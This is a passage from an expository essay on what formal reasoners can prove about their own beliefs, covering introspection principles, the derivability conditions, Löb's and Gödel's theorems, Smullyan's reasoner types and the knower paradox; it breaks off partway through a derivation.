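# Self-knowledge in bounded reasoners: believing that one cannot prove something, and knowing that one believes it

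## Reasoners, proofs and beliefs about beliefs

Logicians, epistemologists and theorists of agency all study self-knowledge in reasoners, meaning what an agent that draws conclusions by fixed rules can conclude about its own conclusions. For instance, they study whether it can establish that it cannot prove some statement, or whether it believes that it believes what it does. The subject draws on epistemic logic and metamathematics. Epistemic logic treats "knows that" and "believes that" as logical operators; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates its formal study to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951 and its standard semantics to Jaakko Hintikka's book of 1962. Metamathematics studies formal theories as mathematical objects, including what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Two of its results set most of the limits on self-knowledge: Kurt Gödel's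 second incompleteness theorem of 1931, on whether a theory can prove its own consistency, and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955, on whether a theory can prove its own reliability.

Here, a reasoner is an agent whose beliefs are the sentences it derives from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so "believes", "derives" and "proves" mean the same thing. T is a reasoner regarded as a formal theory. □φ is a sentence in the reasoner's own language that means the reasoner can prove φ. ⊥ is a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1; ¬ means "not", → means "if ... then" and ↔ means "if and only if".

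### One reasoner and a parcel

Suppose a small reasoner has two axioms about a parcel: "if the parcel left on Monday, it arrives by Thursday" and "it arrives by Thursday". It uses the rules of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Let φ be "the parcel left on Monday".

The reasoner cannot derive φ. The parcel could have gone by express on Wednesday, which would make both axioms true and φ false, and correct rules never derive a falsehood from truths. This argument is an onlooker's. The reasoner itself has no belief about whether it can derive φ, and its language cannot yet express one.

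We now add the symbol □ to the language and the sentence ¬□φ to the axioms. The reasoner then believes ¬□φ, that is, that it cannot prove that the parcel left on Monday. This belief happens to be true, but a careless designer could just as easily have added "I cannot prove that the parcel arrives by Thursday", which is false because the parcel's arrival by Thursday is an axiom.

A reasoner with ¬□φ among its axioms does not yet have the second-order belief that it believes ¬□φ. That belief is the sentence □¬□φ, which the reasoner cannot yet derive because none of its axioms is about which sentences are axioms. The designer has to either add □¬□φ as an axiom or supply a rule that produces it, such as one that lets the reasoner derive □ψ whenever it has derived ψ.

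To know that it believes ¬□φ, the reasoner needs more than the second-order belief □¬□φ. That belief must be true, so the reasoner must in fact derive ¬□φ. The first-order belief ¬□φ can itself be false, just as people can know that they hold an opinion that turns out to be wrong. The second-order belief must also not be true merely by luck. Suppose the designer tossed one coin to decide whether to include ¬□φ and another to decide whether to include □¬□φ, and both came up heads. The reasoner's belief about its belief would be true, but the reasoner would still have held it if the first coin had come up tails. The rule is more reliable because it yields □ψ only where the reasoner has derived ψ.

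How much better depends on one's theory of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* contrasts the classical account with the reliabilist account that Alvin Goldman defended. On the classical account, knowledge is true belief based on reasons that the believer can determine, by reflection, to be adequate. For a reliabilist, the rule seems to be enough. Someone who holds the classical account will also ask whether the reasoner can look back at the derivation and see that it was good.

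Two principles of epistemic logic link these conditions. Positive introspection is the principle that whoever believes φ believes that they believe φ (□φ → □□φ). Negative introspection is the principle that whoever does not believe φ believes that they do not believe φ (¬□φ → □¬□φ). If the parcel reasoner satisfied negative introspection, being unable to prove φ would lead it to believe ¬□φ. If it satisfied positive introspection, believing ¬□φ would lead it to believe □¬□φ.

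Both introspection principles hold automatically in the standard model of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see, but cannot tell whether a silent dog is there too. Zoe does not know that there is a dog. She also knows that she does not know it, because the model defines knowledge as truth in every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one, and in all of those situations she lacks the knowledge. Uzquiano's *Epistemic Logic* connects the positive principle, for knowledge, with agents who have unlimited powers of introspection. The principles do not hold automatically for a reasoner that works by deriving things. If it looks for a proof of φ and finds none, it has derived nothing, and it still needs a separate derivation to reach ¬□φ.

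### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

The parcel reasoner had the symbol □ only because a designer added it. A theory of the whole numbers needs no new symbol, because once numbers represent sentences, the theory's own sentences can describe proofs.

We can give every symbol of the language a two-digit number, such as 11 for "0", 12 for "=" and 13 for "1". The sentence 0 = 1 then has the code 111213. A proof is a list of sentences, so we can code it by joining their codes with 99 between them. Checking whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m is mechanical. We split the digits of n into pairs, read off the lines, and check that each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The only requirement on the axioms is that some mechanical procedure can recognise them.

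Even weak theories of arithmetic can express any such mechanical check and carry it out on particular numbers. Schwarz's *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, states the result using a formula Prf(x, y), the proof predicate. If n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, then T proves Prf(n, m); if not, T proves ¬Prf(n, m). The provability predicate Prov(x) means "there is a y such that Prf(y, x)", and □φ is short for Prov applied to the numeral for φ's code.

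For any given number and sentence, T can prove or refute the claim that the number codes a proof of the sentence. If φ has a proof, T can exhibit its code, check it, and conclude □φ. If φ has no proof, T can refute each candidate, but no finite number of these refutations implies ¬□φ, so any proof of ¬□φ has to come from a general argument.

Schwarz warns that □φ looks as if it contains φ, but it contains only a numeral for φ's code. Two sentences therefore cannot be swapped inside the box merely because both are true. The box also always refers to a particular reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that formal provability is relative to a system, so a result about what T can prove about itself leaves open whether someone else can establish the same thing about T by a conclusive argument.

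### Sentences about themselves

Once sentences have codes, a sentence can be about its own code. The diagonal lemma makes this precise. For every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for the code of D.

Let A(x) be "x is even". The lemma promises a sentence D which T proves equivalent to "the code of D is even". The obvious way to build it, writing D's own code inside D, fails, since under the usual codings no sentence contains the numeral for its own code. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gets round this by putting into the sentence a recipe for computing the code:

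1. Substituting a number into a formula is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it: from the code of a formula and a number n, compute the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of the variable.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "putting x into the formula whose code is x gives a sentence whose code is even".
3. B(x) has a code of its own. Call it k, and let D be the sentence B(k).
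4. D therefore means that putting k into the formula with code k gives a sentence with an even code. But the formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. T can do this computation, and so it proves D ↔ "the code of D is even".

Whether D is true depends only on the coding. Written out in full, D ends with a closing bracket, and under the two-digit scheme a sentence's code is even exactly when its last symbol has an even number. D is therefore true if the closing bracket is numbered 16 and false if it is numbered 17.

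The sentences that cause trouble come from the same construction, with provability in place of evenness. If A(x) is ¬Prov(x), the construction gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G holds exactly when the reasoner cannot prove it. If A(x) is "if x is provable, then φ", the construction gives, for any φ, a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Gödel's second theorem uses G, and Löb's theorem uses ψ.

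### The derivability conditions

Arguments about what T can prove about its own proofs seldom need the details of the coding. They need three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a more complicated set of conditions in 1939. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb put them into this form in the paper that contains his theorem.

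D1 means that whatever the reasoner believes, it believes that it believes. To see why this holds for arithmetic, suppose T proves φ. Then some number n codes the proof, and T can prove that n codes a proof of φ, and therefore that some number does. D2 means that the reasoner believes its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. This holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ, and elementary arithmetic can verify that this always works.

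D3 means that, for each φ, the reasoner believes that if it can prove φ, then it can prove that it can prove φ. Proving D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T itself, which Schwarz estimates takes about a dozen pages even for Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

D3 amounts to positive introspection as epistemic logicians write it, but D1 also gives a kind of positive introspection, and the two are easy to confuse. D1 is the rule that from a proof of φ one can obtain a proof of □φ, so a reasoner that obeys it is in fact positively introspective. Under D3, the reasoner believes the sentence □φ → □□φ, which expresses that it is positively introspective about φ. Perlis's *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) distinguishes reading a theory of an agent's beliefs as the agent's own conclusions from reading it as the conclusions of someone else reasoning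 about the agent. An onlooker who asserts "when it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ" is right if D1 holds, and D3 is the condition that the reasoner asserts the same of itself.

D1 and D3 differ in what they allow when the reasoner supposes something for the sake of argument. D1 applies only to sentences the reasoner has proved. It does not let the reasoner suppose φ and infer □φ, because a sentence such as "the parcel left on Monday" may well be true even if the reasoner cannot prove it. D3 does work under a supposition, so the reasoner can argue "suppose I could prove φ; then I could also prove that I can prove it", and continue from there even if it never proves φ. The proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems both contain a step of this kind, which D1 alone would not justify.

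The three conditions do not determine what □ means. The predicate "x is the code of a sentence", which Schwarz gives as an exercise, trivially satisfies all three but does not express provability. So a theorem that uses only D1 to D3 holds for anything that satisfies them, including many kinds of belief. The conditions do not include the soundness principle □φ → φ, "whatever I can prove is true". Epistemic logicians assume the corresponding principle when □ means knowledge, but by Löb's theorem a consistent reasoner of this kind can prove it only for those φ that it already proves.

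### Smullyan's logicians

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), Raymond Smullyan turned these ideas into a theory of reasoners and their beliefs. He ranks reasoners by how much they believe about their own reasoning, and each type has all the properties of the one before it.

| Type | What the reasoner gains | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It believes every tautology (every sentence true by its propositional form alone), and its beliefs are closed under modus ponens | if it believes φ and φ → ψ, it believes ψ |
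| 2 | It believes that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens | it believes (□φ and □(φ → ψ)) → □ψ, which is D2 |
| 3 | It is normal | if it believes φ, it believes □φ, which is D1 |
| 4 | It believes that it is normal | it believes □φ → □□φ, which is D3 |

A reasoner of type 4 is thus one that knows propositional logic and satisfies all three derivability conditions. Smullyan applies the same definitions to formal systems, replacing "believed" with "provable". Peano Arithmetic is a system of type 4.

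The ladder stops at type 4, because a reasoner of type 4 already believes that it is of type 4. It believes each tautology and each sentence expressing that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, and because it is normal, it also believes that it believes them. By definition it believes that it is normal, and by normality it believes that it believes this. These beliefs cover everything that makes a reasoner type 4, though it holds them instance by instance, for each φ and ψ, and not as a single general sentence. A reasoner of type 4 can therefore prove about itself whatever an onlooker can prove by propositional logic about all reasoners of type 4. A reasoner of type 3 may not believe that it is of type 3, since it can be normal without believing that it is normal.

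Smullyan calls a reasoner consistent if it never believes ⊥. For reasoners of type 1 and above, this is equivalent to never believing both a sentence and its negation, and to there being at least one sentence the reasoner doesn't believe. A reasoner believes that it is consistent if it believes ¬□⊥, the consistency statement. A reasoner can be consistent without having this belief, and having it doesn't make a reasoner consistent, because an inconsistent reasoner of type 1 believes every sentence, including ¬□⊥.

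A reasoner is stable if, whenever it believes □φ, it also believes φ, so it never believes that it has a belief it lacks. This is the converse of being normal, which requires a reasoner that believes φ to also believe □φ. A reasoner is modest if it believes □φ → φ only when it believes φ. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if it believes □φ → φ for every φ, whether or not it believes φ.

Believers correspond closely to formal systems, except that a believer can reject the assumptions that produce a self-referring sentence. Smullyan produces such sentences by placing the reasoner on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and where a native says, "You will never believe that I am a knight." A visitor who accepts the rules of the island believes a sentence of the form k ↔ ¬□k, where k is "this native is a knight". A prudent visitor can decline to believe the rules.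 In arithmetic, the corresponding sentence can't be avoided this way, because the diagonal lemma makes it a theorem.

The inconsistency depends on that self-referential sentence. Smullyan remarks that in general nothing stops a reasoner of type 4 from believing in its own consistency, and the parcel reasoner shows that beliefs about unprovability can be harmless without self-reference. Suppose we make it type 4 by adding the rule D1 and all the sentences in D2 and D3, and keep ¬□φ among its axioms. If we erase every box from any derivation it can produce, the D2 and D3 sentences become tautologies, each use of D1 repeats a line, and ¬□φ becomes ¬φ. The result is an ordinary derivation from "if it left on Monday, it arrives by Thursday", "it arrives by Thursday" and "it did not leave on Monday". Those three can all be true together, so the reasoner can derive neither ⊥ nor φ. It is therefore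 consistent, and it is right to believe that it cannot prove φ and that it believes so.

### Ways of being bounded

Smullyan admits that even a type 1 reasoner is heavily idealised. There are infinitely many tautologies, so believing them all takes "something like immortality", and "believes" in his definitions means "believes or will believe sooner or later". Such a reasoner is limited only by its axioms and rules, while actual reasoners reach other limits first, such as time.

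One limit on a reasoner is the length of the proofs it can hold. If it can hold proofs of at most k symbols, the relevant sentence is □_k φ, "I have a proof of φ at most k symbols long". Closure under modus ponens then fails. If the proofs of φ and of φ → ψ each just fit, the proof that combines them is too long, and the reasoner can believe both without believing ψ. Normality can fail too, because a proof that one has a proof of φ may exceed k symbols even when the proof of φ does not.

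Effort is a different limit, because a short proof can be hard to find. With an alphabet of twenty symbols there are about 10^260 strings of length 200, and a reasoner with enough memory to hold any one of them could still never search them all. We can distinguish what such a reasoner believes at a glance from what it would believe after an hour's work, and its beliefs about its own beliefs have to specify which of the two they are about.

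Finally, a reasoner may be unable to inspect some of its own states, however much room and time it has. Smullyan's terms can describe this case, because he also defines normality with respect to a single sentence. A reasoner is normal with respect to a sentence if, when it believes the sentence, it also believes that it believes it. For example, a reasoner might log the conclusions of one part of its machinery but not those of another, and so be normal only with respect to the logged conclusions. It may then believe some unlogged conclusion ψ while also believing ¬□ψ. Smullyan calls such a reasoner peculiar. Its belief in ¬□ψ is false, but it need not be inconsistent. A fully normal reasoner with the same two beliefs would be inconsistent, because it would also believe □ψ.

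## Believing that one cannot prove something

The parcel reasoner could believe that it cannot prove that the parcel left on Monday, and stay consistent. But by Löb's theorem, a reasoner that believes the usual axioms of arithmetic and satisfies D1 to D3 is inconsistent if it believes ¬□φ for even one sentence φ, however absurd.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Let T be a theory with ordinary propositional logic, the three derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

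Suppose, then, that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Roughly, ψ means "if I can prove this very sentence, then φ". T can prove each of these lines in turn:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). D1, applied to line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). From line 2 by D2.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). D2 again.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). From lines 3 and 4.
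6. □ψ → □□ψ. D3. **This is the line that uses positive introspection.**
7. □ψ → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ. The assumption.
9. □ψ → φ. From lines 7 and 8.
10. (□ψ → φ) → ψ. The other half of the equivalence.
11. ψ. From lines 9 and 10.
12. □ψ. D1, applied to line 11.
13. φ. From lines 9 and 12.

Lines 1 to 7 show what would follow if the reasoner could prove ψ. It would have a proof of □ψ → φ, because ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. By line 6 it would also have a proof of □ψ, and modus ponens would then give it a proof of φ. It needs D3 to get the proof of □ψ because it is only supposing that it can prove ψ. By line 12 it has proved ψ outright, so D1 is enough. The assumption about φ enters only at line 8, so T proves line 7 for every φ.

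Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves H ↔ □H. It does, by Löb's theorem, because T proves □H → H. This rules out the other apparent possibility, that H is false and unprovable.

The philosopher Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021) why the theorem is surprising. If the axioms of T are sound, whatever T proves is true, so every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true. Yet T can prove such a sentence only when it can also prove φ.

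Smullyan gives a more everyday example in *Forever Undecided*. A reasoner with rheumatism asks his doctor whether a cure works, and the doctor replies that it will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner has no other evidence. But if he is of type 4 and has a sentence like ψ for every φ (Smullyan calls such a reasoner reflexive), then trusting the doctor is enough to make him believe that the cure will work, and it will if the doctor was right.

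### From one contradiction to every sentence

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. In propositional logic ¬A is equivalent to A → ⊥, so the consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the soundness principle for a contradiction. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that it is consistent. When φ is ⊥, ψ is equivalent to ¬□ψ, so ψ is Gödel's sentence G.

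We can prove that arithmetic is consistent, though not by a proof that can be formalised in arithmetic itself. Smullyan quotes a populariser who concluded from this limit that we can never know that arithmetic is consistent, and he calls the conclusion nonsense.

Let φ be any sentence. A contradiction implies everything, so T proves ⊥ → φ. By D1 and D2 it also proves □⊥ → □φ, and hence the contrapositive, ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. In other words, if there is something I cannot prove, then I am consistent. So if T proves ¬□φ, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

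A consistent reasoner of this kind therefore never believes that it cannot prove a given sentence, even though such beliefs would often be true. For example, if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof that 2 + 2 = 5, and this fact can be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that sentence, although it can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5.

The reasoner can work this out about itself. To see how, we need Löb's theorem as a sentence that T proves, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and the proof above has already done most of the work:

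- T proves □(□φ → φ) → □(□ψ → φ), because line 7 is a theorem and so, by D1, T can prove that it is provable.
- T proves □(□ψ → φ) → □ψ, by applying D1 and D2 to line 10.
- T proves □ψ → □φ, which is line 7 itself.

Chaining these gives □(□φ → φ) → □φ. With ⊥ for φ, it becomes □¬□⊥ → □⊥. And since T proves ¬□φ → ¬□⊥ for every φ, D1 and D2 give □¬□φ → □¬□⊥. Putting the last two together,

□¬□φ → □⊥.

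The reasoner thus believes, for each φ, "if I ever believe that I cannot prove φ, I am inconsistent". When φ is ⊥, the converse □⊥ → □¬□⊥ also holds, because a contradiction implies everything. So the reasoner also believes "I am consistent if and only if I do not believe that I am consistent".

A stable reasoner believes φ whenever it believes □φ, so if it believed in its own inconsistency (□⊥), it would also believe ⊥ and so be inconsistent. As *Forever Undecided* points out, a reasoner of this kind that is both consistent and stable therefore never decides whether it is consistent.

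Smullyan calls a type 4 reasoner "type G" if it believes □(□φ → φ) → □φ for every φ, and he shows that a type 4 reasoner is of type G exactly when it is reflexive. The parcel reasoner is of type 4 but not reflexive, which is how it can believe ¬□φ and remain consistent. Reasoners that lack some form of positive introspection can do so too. The proof uses positive introspection in only one line, but the dependence also holds in reverse. Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently discovered that a type 3 reasoner that believes all the sentences □(□φ → φ) → □φ must also believe D3. To see why, let χ be the sentence "φ and □φ". The reasoner believes φ → (□χ → χ), since □χ implies □φ. By D1 and D2 it believes □φ → □(□χ → χ), so by Löb's theorem for χ it believes □φ → □χ. Since □χ implies □□φ, it believes □φ → □□φ, which is D3.

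A simple approach is to add ¬□φ as an axiom, as the parcel reasoner's designer did. Perlis, in *Languages with Self Reference II*, considers adding the sentence □⊥ → ⊥ to a theory S. For any reasonable S, the enlarged theory is consistent, but the box still refers to provability in S, so the new axiom is about S rather than the enlarged theory. If we redefine the box to include proofs that use the new axiom, the enlarged theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

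Perlis takes this as a reason not to model everyday belief on provability. He argues that a reasoner that believes 0 ≠ 1 should be able to conclude that it does not believe 0 = 1. This inference, though attractive, depends on the principle that whoever believes ¬φ does not believe φ. A reasoner that accepts this principle about itself has accepted that it is consistent, which a reasoner of type G cannot consistently do.

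### The visitor and the moon

One of Smullyan's island puzzles presents the argument as a story, which starts with a visitor who believes that she is consistent. We can start one step earlier, with a visitor who believes that she will never believe that the moon is made of cheese, which sounds much more modest.

She is a type 4 reasoner who accepts the rules of the island of truthful knights and lying knaves. As before, a native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

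The visitor reasons that if she were inconsistent, she would believe everything, including that the moon is made of cheese. She is sure she will never believe that, so she concludes that she is consistent. She then supposes that she comes to believe the native is a knight. In that case she would believe his statement that she does not believe he is a knight. But she keeps track of her own beliefs, so she would also believe that she does believe he is a knight. (Here she reasons about her own introspection under a supposition, as T does at line 6.) That would make her inconsistent, but she has concluded that she is consistent, so she will never believe that he is a knight. This is what he told her, so he told the truth and is a knight.

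She now believes that he is a knight, and she notices that she believes it. He said she never would, so she concludes that he is a knave. From this contradiction she can infer anything, including that the moon is made of cheese. If her other beliefs were consistent, her original belief about the moon would have been true as long as she did not hold it.

### Minds that are not machines

The reasoners so far have had axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's results to argue that human minds are different. If my mind were a machine, a program could list the mathematical sentences I accept, and their consequences would form a theory. Some true sentence G would then be unprovable in the theory. But I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. I therefore accept G, so the theory contains it, and the supposition that I am a machine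 leads to a contradiction.

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Lucas takes for granted that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes. Schwarz then argues that the ban on believing in one's own consistency applies whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

He adds to the language of arithmetic a predicate B, where B(⌜φ⌝) means "I believe φ". He then uses B to define a second predicate, BC, where BC(⌜φ⌝) means that φ follows, in Peano Arithmetic, from finitely many sentences I believe. Let B* be the set of all such consequences. If a program could list my beliefs, and they are consistent with Peano Arithmetic, then B* is a theory of the kind Gödel studied, with BC in the role of □. By Löb's theorem, B* does not contain ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝). Since B* includes everything I believe, I do not believe that sentence.

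This argument needs the program only for D3. D2 holds for BC whatever I believe, and so does D1 as Schwarz states it, for theorems of Peano Arithmetic. If a program can list my beliefs, BC(⌜φ⌝) amounts to the claim that a search will eventually succeed, and arithmetic can prove D3 for claims of that form. This proof of D3 is not available if no program can list them.

Schwarz proposes positive introspection as a substitute, the assumption that whenever I believe something, I believe that I believe it. Suppose BC(⌜φ⌝) holds. Then there are sentences A₁, …, Aₙ that I believe, and a proof in Peano Arithmetic that they imply φ. By introspection I also believe each of the sentences "I believe A₁", …, "I believe Aₙ", and the proof can be checked in Peano Arithmetic. So my beliefs about what I believe imply that φ is a consequence of my beliefs, which is BC(⌜BC(⌜φ⌝)⌝), as D3 requires. The argument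 does not refer to programs.

Schwarz's proof sketch works in Peano Arithmetic with positive introspection added as an axiom, so for Löb's theorem to apply to my beliefs, I have to accept the introspection principle as well as satisfy it. This is again the difference between D1 and D3. The theorem does not obviously apply to someone who always notices their beliefs but has no view on whether they do.

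In April 2026 a commenter on the post, whom Schwarz addresses as Alexander, found a more serious gap. Schwarz had said his result means that I cannot consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. But that belief is about me, and need not be mathematical. Someone could have 0 = 0 as their only mathematical belief and also believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. There is nothing wrong with their beliefs, which include the one the argument was meant to rule out but not the sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝).

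One could add the premise that whoever believes in their own consistency also believes the formal sentence, but Alexander doubts this too. Suppose I have only finitely many arithmetical beliefs. The obvious way to write "n is the code of something I believe" in arithmetic is to list the codes, saying that n is this number, or that number, and so on. A sentence containing such a list normally has a larger code than any number in the list, so it cannot be one of the listed beliefs. A more compact coding might avoid this, but only if the codes of my beliefs happen to be compressible enough.

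Schwarz conceded the gap. He still suspects that there is a real paradox nearby, and thinks it odd in itself that the consequences of one's beliefs cannot include ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝). Alexander agreed that this part is surprising.

I think the concession limits what the theorem implies about people more than what it implies about reasoners as defined here. Such a reasoner's beliefs are sentences, and "I cannot prove a contradiction" is a particular one of them. A person may have several ways of thinking about their own beliefs, and the theorem constrains only those that behave like the predicate BC.

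### The paradox of the knower

Knowledge looks like a safer subject than belief, since nobody can know a falsehood. In fact it makes matters worse. Let K be a predicate added to the language of arithmetic, where K(⌜φ⌝) means "I know φ". Knowledge is factive, meaning that what one knows is true, so we also add the sentence K(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ. Schwarz derives the trouble as follows:

1. G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝). The diagonal lemma supplies such a G.
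2. K(⌜G⌝) → G. Factivity.
3. K(⌜G⌝) → ¬K(⌜G⌝). From lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(⌜G⌝). From line 3.
5. G. From lines 1 and 4.

I have deduced G from the axioms of arithmetic and one instance of factivity. If I know those premises and can gain knowledge by deduction, then I know G. But by line 4, I do not know G.

This derivation needs only factivity and the step from having proved something to knowing it, which is much less than Löb's theorem needs. It doesn't use D2 or D3, and it works whether or not a program could list what I know.

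*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* credits the paradox to David Kaplan and Richard Montague, who published it in 1960, and the corresponding result for necessity to Montague's 1963 paper. In 1980 Richmond Thomason extended the problem to belief, which can be false. In Perlis's statement of the result, the believer accepts a suitable theory of arithmetic and all logically valid sentences, its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, and it believes that it believes whatever it believes. It also believes, for each φ, "if I believe φ, then φ". That is, it thinks its beliefs are true, though Thomason does not require them to be. Such a believer believes everything, because by Löb's theorem each belief of the form "if I believe φ, then φ" leads to a belief in φ.

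A comment in the April 2026 exchange makes a good case that much of the knower paradox is really the liar paradox. Suppose we replace "I know φ" with "φ is true, and nobody has written φ in giant neon letters on the far side of the moon". This is also factive, so the same five lines give us a sentence G and the conclusion that G is not both true and absent from the moon. But we have proved G, so presumably it is true, and therefore someone has written it on the moon. The comment acknowledges that the step from G to "G is true" can be disputed. Schwarz replied that he had turned to belief partly for this reason, to find out whether there are paradoxes about attitudes that do not simply derive from the liar.

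### Which premise to give up

**Closure under deduction.** Since it seems part of the meaning of "know" that whatever is known is true, Schwarz thinks the easiest way to block the paradox is to deny that I can come to know G by going through its proof. But each step of the proof is elementary, and people ordinarily gain knowledge by such steps. Alexander suggested that G, written out in full, may be too long and ugly for a human being to grasp, but acknowledged that the paradox would return for a cleverer being. This response would be especially damaging to Lucas, because his argument needs the premise that following a proof of G leads one to accept G.

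Perlis constructs a consistent theory along these lines. It defines knowledge as true belief and restricts the truth predicate to avoid the liar paradox. If the theory proves φ, it also proves that the reasoner believes φ. It also proves that if the reasoner knows φ, then φ. But a proof of φ does not in general establish that the reasoner knows φ. This limit rarely matters for ordinary sentences. For example, the reasoner can prove that it knows that the cat either is or is not on the mat. But for a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence", it cannot prove that it knows that the sentence is either true or false, even though it believes this.

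**Factivity as something one knows.** Perhaps knowledge is factive, but I do not know every instance of the principle that if I know something, it is true. Arithmetic, similarly, cannot prove every instance of its own soundness principle. I find this less convincing for knowledge than for arithmetic. A reasoner may well lack grounds for trusting a particular set of axioms that someone else has grounds to trust, but it is much harder to say what grounds I lack for the claim that if I know G, then G.

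Line 4 follows from line 3 because a sentence that implies its own negation is false. Logicians derive this from contraction, the rule that takes us from A → (A → B) to A → B. The proof of Löb's theorem also relies on contraction to get from lines 5 and 6 to line 7, a step that uses the supposition □ψ twice.

Priest compares Löb's theorem with a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. It can be stated with a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". Reasoning very like Löb's, with truth in place of provability, then proves that Caesar was a frog. The usual response is to deny that "φ is true if and only if φ" holds for every sentence. In his Inference essay, Priest argues that this response does not work for provability, because every instance of □φ → φ is true and a good theory of arithmetic should be able to prove the truths of arithmetic. He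 therefore looks for a fault in the logic, either in contraction or in modus ponens.

Surprisingly, giving up modus ponens works better. Some theories of arithmetic without it prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic, including every instance of □φ → φ, and Löb's proof fails in them. But they also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation, and they avoid proving every sentence only because in their logic a contradiction does not imply everything. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a consistent reasoner that can trust itself.

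Schwarz thinks the premises are built into our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief, and he doesn't regard any of them as simply a mistake. In his view, these concepts are subtly inconsistent, like our concept of truth. We can use them without trouble in most contexts, but we should not base a serious philosophical argument on them.

### Predicates and operators

The most influential response denies that knowledge is a predicate of sentences and treats it as an operator instead. A predicate attaches to a name of a sentence, so K(⌜φ⌝) contains a numeral for the code of φ, while an operator attaches to the sentence itself, as "not" does. The diagonal lemma applies to formulas A(x) whose variable x stands for a code. If "I know that" is an operator, there is no formula "I know x", so the lemma does not produce G. Standard modal logics of knowledge such as S5 treat knowledge as an operator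 and are consistent.

Perlis argues that the operator seems safe because of what the language leaves out. Someone who says "I have a false belief" is talking about beliefs in general, without stating any particular one. We also talk about altering sentences, as in "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood". Perlis thinks that any serious language for everyday reasoning must be able to refer to sentences, substitute one expression for another in them, and assert the result.

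So Perlis adds these means to S5. An unrestricted truth predicate would bring in the liar paradox and prove nothing about knowledge, so he uses a restricted one, based on work by Paul Gilmore and Saul Kripke, that is consistent when added to ordinary first-order logic. Adding it to S5 leads to a contradiction. "I know that x is true" is now a formula with a variable, even though "I know that" is still an operator. Substitution yields a sentence R that is equivalent to "I do not know that R is true". The restriction on the truth predicate affects only sentences in which "not" stands directly in front of "true". In R, "not" stands in front of "know", so "R is true" is equivalent to R, and R is equivalent to "I do not know R". The rest of the argument repeats the knower paradox. It does not use negative introspection, so logics weaker than S5 fail in the same way.

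Perlis also proves that a modal logic becomes inconsistent if it has an unrestricted operator for substituting one formula into another, even without variables. I give this result less weight than the one about S5, because the substitution operator alone causes the contradiction, whether or not the logic is about knowledge. In the S5 result, the truth predicate causes a contradiction only when it is combined with the knowledge operator.

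Patrick Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993), likewise argues that switching from predicates to operators is not enough to escape the paradox. The switch also would not change the results about provability for a reasoner that believes arithmetic. Its designer can choose to express "I know that" with an operator, but the formula Prov(x) and the sentences that the diagonal lemma builds from it are already in the language of arithmetic.

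## Holding a belief without believing that one holds it

A reasoner that believes arithmetic and satisfies D1 to D3 cannot consistently believe that it cannot prove a contradiction. But it can believe that a slightly weaker reasoner cannot prove one, and it then also believes that the weaker reasoner does not believe this about itself.

### One more axiom

Let T be Peano Arithmetic, and let S be T with the added axiom Con(T), the sentence ¬□⊥. Here □ means provability in T, even in proofs carried out in S.

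S proves ¬□⊥ because it is an axiom. Another belief takes three lines:

1. □¬□⊥ → □⊥. T proves this, which is Gödel's second theorem carried out inside T, and S proves whatever T proves.
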